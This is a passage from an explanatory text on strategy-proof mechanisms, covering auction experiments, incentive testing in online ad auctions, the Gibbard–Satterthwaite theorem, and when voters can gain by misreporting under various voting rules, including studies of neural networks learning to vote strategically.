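Obvious strategy-proofness also prevents groups from misreporting together in a way that benefits every member. Suppose a group could do this. When its first member departs from the truth, one possible outcome of deviating is better for her than one possible outcome of honesty, so honesty isn't obviously dominant. No way of staging the questions can therefore make the pivotal mechanism for the bridge obviously strategy-proof, because Anna and Bram could both lower their taxes by reporting 0 together when the types were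 4, 3 and 22.

### What bidders do

In a 1987 laboratory experiment that Li describes in his survey, Kagel, Harstad and Levin set what a prize was worth to each participant and observed whether participants bid that amount. Each participant played 30 rounds of one auction format. Theory predicts that the price will equal the second-highest value. It did in 76 percent of the ascending auctions, but in no more than 20 percent of the sealed second-price auctions. Bids in the sealed auctions were still far from the participants' values after 30 rounds.

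Li ran a larger comparison in 2015 with 144 people at Ohio State University, who bid in groups of four. He measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the price was from where honest bidding would have put it. He also tested variants with an unfamiliar rule, in which the highest bidder won only if she beat the second-highest bid by more than a random markup of up to 3 dollars, and paid the markup on top of that bid. These are the average gaps in dollars:

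| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| With a random markup | 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| With a random markup | 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

If everyone bid honestly in the standard auctions, the winner would gain about 4 dollars on average, which is less than the typical error with sealed bids.

Bidders in an auction may also be confused about what the prize is worth to their rivals. Li avoided this difficulty by testing a serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in order of priority, with four cash prizes whose amounts everyone could see. In one version, participants submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each of them the highest-ranked prize that was still left. In the other, they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. With lists, 36 percent of games ended differently from how they would have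 if everyone had ranked the prizes by value, compared with 7 percent when participants took turns.

The list version is strategy-proof but not obviously so. Someone who swaps the top two prizes might receive the second-best, and someone who lists them honestly might receive the third-best. This happens only when the others choose differently in the two cases, so it is no reason to swap, but that swap was the most common error. Li later repeated the test with 404 people who played only once, for prizes twelve times as large. The error rates were 40 percent with lists and 8 percent with turns, and people who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

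In Li's clock auctions, unlike his sealed auctions, participants watched the price rise, made their decisions as it rose, and saw how many rivals were still bidding. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these features in a Berlin experiment published in 2022, with about 70 participants per format. In one format, people submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock play out the auction and were dropped automatically when the price reached their bid. Truthful bidding isn't obviously dominant there, because they had made their decisions before the clock started. In another, they bid live on a clock, which made truthful bidding obviously dominant, but they couldn't see how many rivals remained.

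After the first three rounds, showing the clock after sealed bids closed about half of the gap between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Live bidding, the only one of these changes that makes honesty obviously dominant, closed another 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Showing bidders how many rivals remained closed almost 40 percent, though in theory this information is useless to a bidder who knows her own value.

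These results count against obviousness as an explanation of what experienced bidders do. By the end, about 40 percent of bids in the plain sealed auction were more than a euro above the bidder's value, compared with under 20 percent in every other format. Part of the problem with sealed bids seems to be what people learn from the outcome of each round. The payoffs in the table give the 10-dollar bidder no reason to overbid, since bidding 11 has a worse worst case than bidding 10 and the same best case. But an overbid usually does no harm, so a bidder, like the subjects who used the pivotal mechanism, can overbid for several rounds without seeing why it is a mistake.

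The theory did better in the first round, where the average error was 6 to 10 euros in the live clock auctions and 12 to 15 in the sealed ones. This matters for people who bid only once. Familiarity could also explain the gap, because most people have seen an auction with a rising price. In the unfamiliar auctions with a markup, live bidding gave no advantage even at the start, although participants had already played ten standard auctions by then. The Berlin experiment did not include serial dictatorships, so it does not contradict Li's results for them.

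Language models also have trouble with mechanisms that aren't obviously strategy-proof. *Engineering Simplicity* extends earlier results for second-price auctions to matching. The models it tested often gave false rankings in a standard matching procedure, but they were almost always truthful when the same procedure ran step by step in an obviously strategy-proof form.

### How much to show bidders about each other

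A clock auction requires all bidders to be present at once, which doesn't suit a website where people bid over several days. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, ask what such a site should show to people who arrive later.

To be strategy-proof, an auction must not show bidders anything about earlier bids. If bidders announce their bids in turn, a later bidder who sees an honest bid could respond in a way that makes the honest bidder wish she had lied.

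Yet experiments in several settings have found that people choose better when they see more of what others have done, even if this means that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Nagel and Saitto propose a compromise, the as-if dominant strategy mechanism, in which each agent has a strategy that would be dominant if the others acted only on their own private information. When all the agents use such strategies, none of them regrets it, whatever the types turn out to be. A person who doesn't think about how others might react therefore plays well, and a sophisticated person can't gain by playing differently.

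Under their definition, a second-price auction may show the losing bids but must hide the highest one, as eBay does. Suppose the leading bid is 12 and a newcomer values the object at 10. If she could see the 12, she would know that she couldn't win at a price worth paying, so she would have no reason to prefer bidding 10 to bidding nothing, although her choice could change what the winner pays. If she can't see the leading bid, she might still win as far as she knows, so she has a reason to bid 10.

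This doesn't settle how much a given site should show. We can work out mathematically what a site can disclose without upsetting the incentives, but we need experiments to learn whether people bid more honestly as a result. Nagel and Saitto add that information about others' bids can help bidders collude when they meet repeatedly.

### When bidders cannot see the rule

The bidders discussed so far knew how the auction worked, even if they couldn't reason it through, but internet advertisers often don't know. When Google began selling advertisements by auction, it claimed that the auction used Nobel Prize-winning economics to remove "that feeling you've paid too much". This implied that the auction was strategy-proof, which it wasn't. Li's survey treats the claim as a genuine mistake.

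The mistake was easy to make. Google used a generalised second-price auction, which sells several positions on a page and charges each winner the next-highest bid per click. With a single position, this is a second-price auction. Suppose that there are two positions, which bring 10 clicks and 8 clicks, and that an advertiser who values a click at 10 has two rivals who bid 9 and 2. If she bids 10, she gets the top position, pays 9 per click and gains 10 in total. If she bids 5, she gets the lower position, pays 2 per click and gains 64. Comparing the best and worst outcomes of each bid wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because with either bid she gets nothing at worst and the top position for free at best.

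Even an accurate description of an auction may not reassure a bidder who can't check that the seller follows it. Suppose that Fay bids 7 in a sealed second-price auction and Emil bids 5. The seller can tell Fay that the second-highest bid was 6.99, and she can't check. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) studies auctioneers who will break the rules if no single bidder can detect it. It considers auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. Among the sealed auctions of this kind, only the first-price auction gives the auctioneer no reason to cheat, because the winner pays her own bid and so knows the price. Among the strategy-proof ones, only the ascending auction does, because an auctioneer who invents a rival to push up the price risks losing the sale.

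Li's second theorem in his 2017 article concerns an organiser who communicates with each agent privately and can make each agent only promises whose breach that agent could personally detect. The organiser can carry out a decision rule with such promises if and only if the rule has an obviously strategy-proof form.

The US Federal Communications Commission used such a form in a spectrum auction that ended in 2017, in which it paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. It made each station an offer and then lowered it in steps. At each step, a station could quit and keep its rights, or continue and either sell at the current offer or receive a lower one. Deciding which stations could share a channel without interference involved up to 2.7 million constraints, and most bidders didn't have the computing power to check the commission's software. But a station that knew what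 its rights were worth could see, without checking the software, that it should quit once the offer fell below that amount.

Advertising auctions rarely offer such a guarantee. The software behind them has grown too large for people to verify by hand, according to *Challenges in Online Ad Marketplaces* (Schrijvers, 2021). *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) describes two common practices that give bidders a reason to lie even when each auction would be strategy-proof on its own. In one, the winner of an auction on a buying platform has to compete again in the publisher's auction. In the other, the seller sets a minimum price that depends on the bids, such as half of the highest bid. Under that rule, an advertiser who values a space at 10 and faces a best rival bid of 2 pays 5 if she bids truthfully, but she can win the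 space for 2 by bidding 4.

An advertiser who takes part in thousands of auctions can look for such effects without seeing any code. She divides the auctions at random into blocks, bids her true value in one block and other amounts in the rest, and records how often she wins and what she pays. Feng and colleagues use these records to estimate what they call IC regret, the average gain from the best false bid over the truth:

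$$\text{regret}(v_i) = \max_{b_i} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, b_{-i})\,\big].$$

Here $v_i$ is the advertiser's true value, $b_i$ is a bid she might make, and the average is over $b_{-i}$, the others' bids. A strategy-proof auction has a regret of 0.

The size of the regret matters because almost no real system is perfectly strategy-proof. Suppose an advertiser has a value of 7 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In a first-price auction, her best bid is 3.50 and her regret is 1.225. In a second-price auction with a minimum price of half the highest bid, her best bid is 5.60 and her regret is about 0.12, a tenth as much. Neither auction is strategy-proof, but she is likely to find it worth hiring someone to work out her bids only in the first-price auction.

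A test bid loses money if it turns out to be worse than a truthful bid, so Feng and colleagues let an algorithm choose the test bids. At each step it picks the bids that might be the most profitable, given the results so far and the remaining uncertainty, so it wastes fewer auctions on poor bids. They also consider a company that bids for many advertisers and wants to find the value at which regret is greatest. Their method assumes that the competition stays the same on average during the test.

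A seller may also use today's bids to set tomorrow's prices. An advertiser who always bids 10 may find that the minimum price creeps up towards 10. Each auction on its own might be strategy-proof, yet she would pay less over time if she bid lower from the start. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) develops tests for this, in which the buyer changes her bids slightly in part of the traffic and checks whether later prices respond. It also shows that many natural ways of doing so fail:

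- Adding a fixed amount to every bid can lead a seller who optimises the minimum price to lower it, so the advertiser might conclude that high bids do her no harm.
- A random split of the traffic tells her nothing unless it matches the groups for which the seller computes prices. If the seller sets one minimum for a whole website, for instance, auctions on that site face the same minimum whichever half of the test they belong to.

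*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) combines two tests on the same traffic. One checks whether honest bidding is best in each auction, and the other checks whether an honest bidder's expected future gains depend on her past bids. On data from a major advertising exchange, the tests could detect first-price and second-price auctions whose minimum prices depended on earlier bids. But Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues point out in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that an advertiser will find the effect of her bids harder to detect if the seller applies other business rules to its minimum prices.

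These tests show an advertiser whether a false bid benefits her on average against the rivals she meets. They can't establish that the rule is strategy-proof, because a false bid might help a bidder against bids that nobody made during the test. An exchange can go further by running its own software on simulated bids. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposes this method for measuring how far an auction is from rewarding honesty.

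Even an exchange cannot feasibly check every combination of bids. Milionis and Pires (2026) prove in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* that the number of trials needed to find a single violation of incentive compatibility can grow exponentially with the number of bidders. With 30 bidders who can each bid high or low, there are about a billion combinations, and the violation may be in any one of them.

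Milionis and Pires instead ask only whether the rule is strategy-proof or far from it, where "far" means that making it strategy-proof would require changing its results for at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all combinations of bids. Their test relies on Roger Myerson's result that some set of prices makes an auction strategy-proof if and only if raising a bid never reduces what the bidder gets. This is the weak monotonicity condition from the bridge, applied to bidders with a single value. The tester picks a bidder at random, fixes the others' bids at random, and looks for a higher bid that wins less. It never rejects a rule that satisfies the condition. The number of trials grows in proportion to $n/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors, so 30 bidders and a threshold of 1 percent require thousands of trials, not a billion. Milionis and Pires prove that no tester can do much better,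 and they extend the method to check the prices as well. The tester has to control every bidder's bid. The exchange, or a regulator with access to its software, could arrange this, but a single advertiser could not.

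## An election with three or more candidates: a false vote that pays or harms depending on the other votes

Elections usually involve no prices or taxes. Each agent is a voter who reports a ranking of the candidates, and her true ranking is her type. Efficiency here means Pareto efficiency. With two candidates, majority voting is strategy-proof. With three or more, the same false vote can help or hurt the voter who casts it, depending on how the others vote.

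### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that when at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, a rule that does not use chance is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one particular voter's first choice always wins.

A dictatorship is also Pareto-efficient, since any other winner would be worse for the dictator. An election can therefore be both strategy-proof and efficient, but only if it ignores every voter but one. The theorem doesn't apply to the pivotal mechanism because its outcomes include taxes. Everybody prefers the same decision with a lower tax, so agents can't rank those outcomes in any order they like.

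Both proofs built on Arrow's theorem, according to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011). Arrow had shown that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a few modest conditions unless one voter decides everything. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a direct proof modelled on Amartya Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem. In an argument of this general kind, one looks for groups of voters who can block a candidate. A group can block $y$ with $x$ if $y$ never wins when everyone in the group ranks $x$ above $y$.

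1. Suppose $x$ wins, and one voter then changes her ranking without lifting any candidate from below $x$ to above it. Then $x$ still wins. If $y$ won instead, and she had ranked $y$ above $x$ before the change, she could have gained by reporting the new ranking. If she had ranked $y$ below $x$, she still does, so a voter whose true ranking is the new one could gain by reporting the old one.
2. If everybody ranks $x$ first, $x$ wins, because some set of reports elects $x$ and step 1 lets us move $x$ to the top of each. It follows that $y$ can't win if everybody ranks $x$ above $y$. If it did, it would still win after everyone moved $x$ and $y$ to the top two places, with $x$ first. So the whole electorate can block any candidate with any other.
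3. One example is enough to establish that a group can block. Suppose that $x$ wins when the group ranks $x$ above $y$ and everybody else ranks $y$ above $x$. By step 1, $x$ still wins after all voters move these two candidates to the top in the order they had them. If $y$ ever won with the group ranking $x$ above $y$, the same changes would lead to the same reports with $y$ as the winner.
4. A group that can block $y$ with $x$ can block any candidate with any other. Let the group rank $x, y, z$ and everyone else $y, z, x$, with all remaining candidates below. The group blocks $y$, and $z$ can't win because everybody prefers $y$, so $x$ wins. Only the group prefers $x$ to $z$, so by step 3 it can block $z$ with $x$. Similar rankings cover the other pairs.
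5. Any such group with two or more members contains a smaller one. Split it into two parts. Let one part rank $x, y, z$, the other $y, z, x$, and everybody outside the group $z, x, y$. The group blocks $z$ with $y$, so $x$ or $y$ wins. If $x$ wins, only one part prefers $x$ to $z$, and that part can block by itself. If $y$ wins, only the other part prefers $y$ to $x$, and it can block by itself.

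We can therefore shrink the whole electorate, step by step, to a single voter who can block every other candidate with her own favourite, which makes her the dictator. The last two steps need a third candidate, so the theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two.

### Candidates on a line

The proof also needs voters to be free to hold any ranking. Suppose instead that the candidates a, b and c stand from left to right, and that on each side of her favourite, every voter likes candidates less the further away they are. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A voter whose favourite is c must then rank b above a, while a voter whose favourite is b may put either a or c second.

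The median rule asks each voter for her favourite and lines up the answers from left to right. With an odd number of voters, the middle answer wins. If three of seven voters name a, three name b and one names c, the fourth answer is b, so b wins.

If Gwen, who named c, named b instead, the winner would not change, and if she named a, a would win, which is worse for her. In general, a voter whose favourite lies to the right of the winner can change the result only by naming a candidate to the winner's left, which moves the result further from her favourite. The same holds, with left and right swapped, for voters whose favourite lies to the left of the winner. The median rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it elects the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves.

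Other rules pass for the same reason. One example, from *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), elects the leftmost favourite that anybody names. In 1980 Hervé Moulin described the whole family. Each rule in it adds $n - 1$ fixed ballots, which nobody casts, to the $n$ voters' answers and elects the median of them all. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states his result, with single-peaked preferences a rule that treats all voters alike is efficient and strategy-proof if and only if it belongs to this family. With these preferences, no group of voters can gain by lying together under a strategy-proof rule either.

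The protection depends on the voters' true preferences. If Gwen ranks c first, a second and b last, she can have a reason to lie under the median rule. When the other voters split three for a and three for b, the rule elects b if she votes honestly and a if she names a.

### Seven voters and one false vote

The same seven people now each vote for one candidate under plurality voting, with ties going to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Gwen ranks c first, then b, then a. She must decide whether to vote for c or b.

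| The six others' votes for a, b, c | Winner if Gwen votes c (truth) | Winner if she votes b | Effect of voting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | a | b | helps |
| 3, 0, 3 | c | a | harms |
| 2, 2, 2 | c | b | harms |
| 4, 1, 1 | a | a | none |

A voter prefers c to b and b to a, and a wins any tie. If the others split 3 for a and 3 for b, her honest vote for c elects a, while a false vote for b elects b, which she prefers. If they split 3 for a and 3 for c, her honest vote elects c, her favourite, while a false vote for b elects a, her last choice.

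The other six votes can produce 28 different tallies. Voting b helps Gwen in one of them, harms her in four and changes nothing in the other 23. If each of the other voters were equally likely to choose any of the three candidates, the false vote would help her about 3 percent of the time and harm her about 26 percent of the time. If a poll showed that c had almost no support, the false vote would be more likely to help her than harm her.

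In the bridge example, with or without taxes, Carla could tell whether a false report would pay just by knowing the rule. Gwen can't, because the same false vote can help or harm her depending on how the others vote.

### When the voter knows all the other votes

If Gwen knows all the other votes, she can try each of her possible votes and compare the winners. Under a rule that uses whole rankings, $m$ candidates allow $m!$ ballots. Five candidates allow 120 ballots, which a computer can check almost instantly, but twenty allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

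For many rules there is a much faster way. Take the Borda rule, which with four candidates gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. Suppose that four other voters have given 9 points to a, 7 to b, 5 to c and 3 to d. A fifth voter ranks them c, b, a, d. If she is honest, a wins with 10 points, against 9 for b and 8 for c. She can look for a better ballot one place at a time:

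1. Could c win? Even in first place it would have only 8 points, and a already has 9.
2. Could b win? In first place it would have 10.
3. For second place, she needs a candidate who will stay behind b with 2 more points. That rules out a, but c would have only 7.
4. For third place, a would reach 10 and win the tie, so she chooses d.
5. That leaves a for last place, and b wins by 10 points to 9.

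With twenty candidates, this takes fewer than 8,000 checks. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, showed that voters can manipulate many standard rules with little computation, and asked whether some rule might make manipulation hard to compute. According to Endriss (2009), in *Complexity of Voting*, they proved that finding a false ballot that helps the voter is NP-complete under a variant of the Copeland rule, which scores candidates by the head-to-head contests they win. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would solve them all.

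Bartholdi and Orlin proved the same in 1991 for the single transferable vote, a rule used in practice. This rule repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. A voter can't work out a false ballot that helps them one place at a time, because the effect of each place depends on which candidates have dropped out by the time that place counts.

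NP-completeness is weak protection against false votes. It matters only when there are many candidates, because with a few the voter can try every ballot. It also concerns only the worst case, and Conitzer and colleagues note evidence that manipulations are easy to find on average or in many cases. For a single voter with full information, they list only two common rules as hard to manipulate: the single transferable vote and ranked pairs, which builds a collective ranking from the largest head-to-head victories down. Borda and every other rule that awards points by place are easy to manipulate, as is the ordinary Copeland rule.

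### When the voter knows something about the other votes

Gwen might know only who would win without her vote. Conitzer and colleagues observe that this rarely gives a cautious voter a reason to lie. Suppose she learns that a is ahead. If the others split 3, 3, 0, a vote for b would help her. But they may also have split 2, 2, 2 or 3, 0, 3, and then an honest vote elects c, so voting for b is not a dominating misreport.

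She learns more from the number of votes for each candidate. If she knows that at most one other person supports c, voting for b can no longer hurt her, because c can't win anyway. It still helps if the others split 3, 3, 0, so voting for b is a dominating misreport.

Gwen could instead ask some of the others how they will vote. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) proposes measuring a rule by the smallest number of other agents' reports that an agent must know before a dominating misreport can exist. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, calculates this number for rules that use only the voters' first choices. If the rule treats voters alike, elects any candidate with a majority of first choices, and never drops a winner when another voter switches to it, the number is half the number of voters, rounded up. Plurality satisfies all three conditions, so Gwen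 needs to know at least four of the six other votes.

Suppose she knows of three votes for a and one for b. Then her favourite, c, can get at most three votes including hers, and would lose the tie to a. Voting b is therefore safe, and it elects b if the last two people also vote b. If she knew only of the three votes for a, the other three people might all vote c, and her false vote would then make c lose.

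Under the median rule with seven voters, who need not have single-peaked preferences, a voter also needs to know about four other votes to cast a false vote safely. If Gwen ranks c, a, b and knows that four others have named a or b, she can safely name a. Yoshimura proves that this number can't exceed half of the votes, rounded up, for any rule that uses only first choices, treats voters alike, elects a unanimous favourite and keeps a winner that gains a vote.

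This number doesn't measure how often a voter can gain by lying. Consider a rule that keeps the current office-holder unless all voters name the same challenger. When there are more voters than candidates, somebody can gain by lying at fewer sets of rankings under this rule than under any other rule that uses only first choices, treats voters alike and lets every candidate win. Yet a voter may need to know just one other vote to recognise an opportunity to lie. Once she learns that somebody has named a different challenger from her favourite, she knows her favourite cannot win. If she prefers that other challenger to the office-holder, she can name the same one without risk.

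Partial knowledge of the other votes can also make it harder to search for a false vote. Conitzer and colleagues consider a voter who knows most of how each of the others ranks the candidates, but not every comparison. For Borda, deciding whether she has a dominating misreport is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if she is missing at most four comparisons in each vote. If she doesn't know where one candidate falls among four others in each vote, one vote can be completed in five ways, and twenty votes can be completed in about $10^{14}$ ways. The problem is also hard for most of the other rules they studied, but not for plurality or for the veto rule, under which each voter names the candidate she wants to lose.

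Some researchers conclude that limiting information about the votes is a promising way to prevent strategic voting. Like the hardness results for full information, their result doesn't show that a typical case is difficult. The difficulty also depends on the voter's goal. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports that for most common rules it is easy to check whether some ballot would elect a chosen candidate however the missing comparisons turn out. It is harder to find a ballot that is never worse than a truthful one and sometimes better.

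### When the voter knows nothing about the other votes

Conitzer and colleagues prove that a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no dominating misreport under Borda, or under any rule that always elects a candidate who beats every other one head to head. With $m$ candidates, the same holds for every rule that awards points by place if there are at least $6(m-2)$ other voters. Gwen's election has three candidates and six other voters, which is exactly the minimum.

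A voter who doesn't know the other votes might instead look for an obvious manipulation, a profitable lie whose best possible outcome is better than the best outcome of voting truthfully, or whose worst is better than the truthful worst. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) shows that she will seldom find one. If no voter has a veto, meaning that no single ballot can rule out a candidate, then every ballot has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, so no lie can improve either. Nobody has a veto under a rule that always elects a candidate ranked first by all but one of the voters. With three or more voters, such rules include the single transferable vote and every rule that elects a candidate who wins all head-to-head contests. Plurality and Borda have no obvious manipulations either. Whether Gwen votes for b or c, any of the three candidates can still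 win.

When a rule gives single voters a veto, a voter can sometimes see that a false vote improves her worst possible result, even if she knows nothing about the other voters' views. Suppose three judges choose among five applicants for a prize. Each judge rejects one applicant, and the oldest applicant whom nobody has rejected wins. One judge ranks the oldest applicant fourth and the youngest last. If she honestly rejects the youngest, the oldest may win. If she rejects the oldest instead, the youngest still can't win, because the judges reject at most three of the five, so at least one older applicant remains. Her worst possible result is then her third choice instead of her fourth.

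Aziz and Lam find the exact condition for this type of rule, in which each of $n$ voters approves of $k$ out of $m$ candidates and a fixed order breaks ties. It has an obvious manipulation if and only if

$$n \le \frac{m-2}{m-k}.$$

For the judges, both sides equal 3. A fourth judge would remove the obvious manipulation, so the problem affects small committees with long lists of candidates.

*Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) studies rules for candidates on a line when preferences aren't single-peaked, and these rules also differ. Under the median rule with three or more voters, any candidate can still win whatever a single voter reports. Under the rule that elects the leftmost favourite, a voter who ranks c, a, b can guarantee that a, the leftmost candidate, wins by naming it, while b might win if the voter honestly names c.

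An obvious manipulation isn't always safe. In an example by Yoshimura, a rule for three voters elects b if anybody votes for b. Otherwise, a wins with two or more votes, and c wins if a has fewer. A voter who ranks a, b, c might get c by voting honestly, while a vote for b guarantees b, so the false vote improves her worst outcome. But if the other two both vote for a, her false vote elects b instead of her favourite, a.

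### When the voter expects her worst result

Plurality and Borda pass the test for obvious manipulations, yet people lie under both. Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, argues that the test is too weak for elections because it assumes that voters know nothing about each other. Polls and prediction markets give them a fair idea of who is likely to win. He also cites Kube and Puppe's experiments with the Borda rule, in which voters with imperfect information lied more often to prevent their worst result than to bring about a result they liked.

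Ikeda therefore proposes a stricter test, based on every list of the others' votes that produces the worst outcome an honest ballot can lead to. A rule is worst-case strategy-proof if no false ballot would help the voter against any of these lists. Under such a rule, a voter who expects the worst has no reason to lie.

Plurality fails, as Gwen's case shows. The split 3, 3, 0 produces her worst outcome, a, and she can prevent it by voting b. Borda also fails, as does the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on.

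In anti-plurality voting, each voter names the candidate she likes least, and the candidate named least often wins. Ikeda proves that, with a fixed order for breaking ties, this rule is worst-case strategy-proof if and only if there are at least $2m - 1$ voters. When there are at least as many voters as candidates, no other rule that awards points by place is worst-case strategy-proof with fixed tie-breaking.

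The number comes from the condition under which a voter's least favourite candidate, $z$, can win although she has voted against it. If $z$ has only her vote against it and each of the other $m - 1$ candidates has at least two, $z$ wins whatever the order for ties. This takes at least $2(m-1)$ votes besides hers, or $2m - 1$ in all. With that many votes, her worst possible outcome is always $z$. If $z$ wins despite her vote, moving that vote to another candidate only strengthens $z$, so lying can't help.

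With fewer voters, the tie-breaking order can prevent $z$ from winning, and then the test concerns her second-worst candidate. Suppose that four voters choose among a, b and c, with ties going to the earlier letter. One voter ranks them b, a, c, and the other three cast one vote against each candidate. If she honestly votes against c, then a and b each have one vote against them, and a wins the tie. If she votes against a instead, her favorite, b, wins.

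With seven voters and three candidates, the rule meets the condition, but a voter may still want to lie in cases other than the worst. Suppose the others cast 4 votes against a and 1 each against b and c. Gwen's honest vote against a then elects b, while a vote against b elects c, her favourite. If the others instead cast 2 votes against each candidate, her honest vote still elects b, but a vote against b elects a, her least favourite.

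The rule also leaves out much of what voters want. Suppose six of the seven rank a, b, c and Gwen ranks c, b, a. There are six votes against c, one against a and none against b, so b wins although six of the seven prefer a. A town that adopts anti-plurality to discourage lies has to accept that such results are possible.

### When the voter learns the winner afterwards

A voter can also ask after the count whether she should have lied. Suppose she voted honestly and learns only who won. She can then work out which votes by the others could have produced that result. She regrets her honesty if another ballot would have been at least as good for her in all of those cases and better in at least one. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2023), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, call a rule regret-free truth-telling if no voter ever regrets her honesty in this sense.

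Under plurality, Gwen can learn from the result that voting b couldn't have hurt her and might have helped. If she votes for c and a wins, the others can't have split 3, 0, 3 or 2, 2, 2, because c would have won. Her honest vote elects c in every split where voting b would have hurt her, so a's win rules out all of them. The split 3, 3, 0 remains possible, and in that case voting b would have helped her.

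When she had heard before voting only that a was ahead, she knew almost as much, but she had no safe lie. The difference is that the announced result already includes her own honest vote. In a single election she learns this too late to use it, but she can act on it if the committee votes again or if a poll includes her own answer.

Borda also fails, as does any rule that uses only first choices, unless it is fully strategy-proof. Arribillaga and colleagues show that the best-known rules that elect the winner of all head-to-head contests fail too. Anti-plurality with a fixed order for ties passes if and only if there are at least $m - 1$ voters. Suppose Gwen votes against a and b wins. The others may have cast 4, 1, and 1 votes against a, b, and c, in which case she should have lied, or 2 against each, in which case a lie would have elected a. She can't tell which from the result, so she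 has no reason to regret her vote.

Another group of rules that can pass elects the candidate whose lowest place on any ballot is highest. If a fixed order breaks ties, these rules pass if and only if the number of voters is at least $m - 1$ or divides $m - 1$. If one voter's ranking breaks ties, they always pass but no longer treat all voters alike.

### When voters agree on their votes

A single voter rarely has an obvious manipulation because one ballot seldom rules out any candidate, but a group has more influence. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) considers a group whose members know each other's rankings but nothing about the outsiders' votes. If the members agree to cast false ballots, their lie is obvious when honest voting by the whole group could elect a candidate whom every member ranks below all the candidates the lie could elect.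 It is also obvious when the lie could elect a candidate whom every member ranks above all the candidates honest voting could elect.

Suppose Gwen and one other voter rank c, b, a, and two more rank b, c, a. If these four vote honestly under plurality rule, b and c get two votes each, and a wins if the other three voters all choose a. If the four agree to vote for b, they have a majority, and b wins however the other three vote. All four prefer b to a, so the plan improves the worst outcome each of them can face.

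Three people out of seven can't do this, because the four outsiders can elect anybody. Under plurality, the smallest group with an obvious manipulation has half the voters, rounded up. Arribillaga and colleagues show that the problem goes well beyond plurality:

- With three or more candidates, a rule that looks only at first choices is free of obvious manipulations by groups if and only if it is a dictatorship.
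- A rule that always elects a majority's first choice can't be free of them with three or more voters and three or more candidates, except with exactly four voters and three candidates.
- In that one case, a rule that gives 1 point for a first place, $t$ for a second and none for a third is free of them if and only if $t$ is at least $1/2$ and below $2/3$. Borda corresponds to $t = 1/2$.

So a large enough group can get around the lack of information that restrains a single voter, but its members have to trust each other. Gwen and her ally prefer c to b, so they have a reason to break the agreement if they expect the outsiders to vote for c.

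### Neural networks and language models as voters

The theorems cover whether a profitable lie exists and whether a voter could recognise it with certainty, but not how much a voter would gain on average by learning from experience. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied this in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically.

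Each network played one voter in simulated elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. It received a number for how much its voter valued each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate or the result of each head-to-head contest. It then output a probability for every possible ranking, of which there are 720 with six candidates. During training, the researchers marked which rankings would have been best for the voter, given all the votes. Afterwards, they measured the network's average gain over an honest vote, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates, and compared it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every vote and always picks a best ballot.

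They tried 26 network sizes and eight voting rules, and generated preferences in three ways. In one, each voter's values were random. In another, each voter's ranking was a random variation on a common one. In the third, voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map, and voters preferred the candidates closest to them.

Borda was easy to manipulate. Networks needed little information to gain from a false vote, and they could be smaller than those needed for Stable Voting, a recent rule based on head-to-head contests. Under the first two ways of generating preferences, large enough networks that knew only who beats whom head to head learned to gain under all eight rules. For most rules, also knowing the size of each victory helped little. Knowing only how many voters ranked each candidate first was much less useful, and with six candidates it gave a clear gain only under plurality.

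Instant runoff, the single transferable vote for one seat, gave an ideal manipulator larger gains than some other rules, but networks with limited information gained little. When voters had positions on a map, even the best networks couldn't gain under Minimax or Split Cycle. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle disregards the weakest defeat in each cycle of head-to-head results.

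One kind of information given to the networks was who would win if everybody voted honestly, which is what a voter knows when she asks whether she regrets an honest vote. Under instant runoff, networks with this information made 30 to 40 percent of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, they gained almost nothing or lost. An honest voter can still have regrets under these two rules, but in these simulations the information helped little on average.

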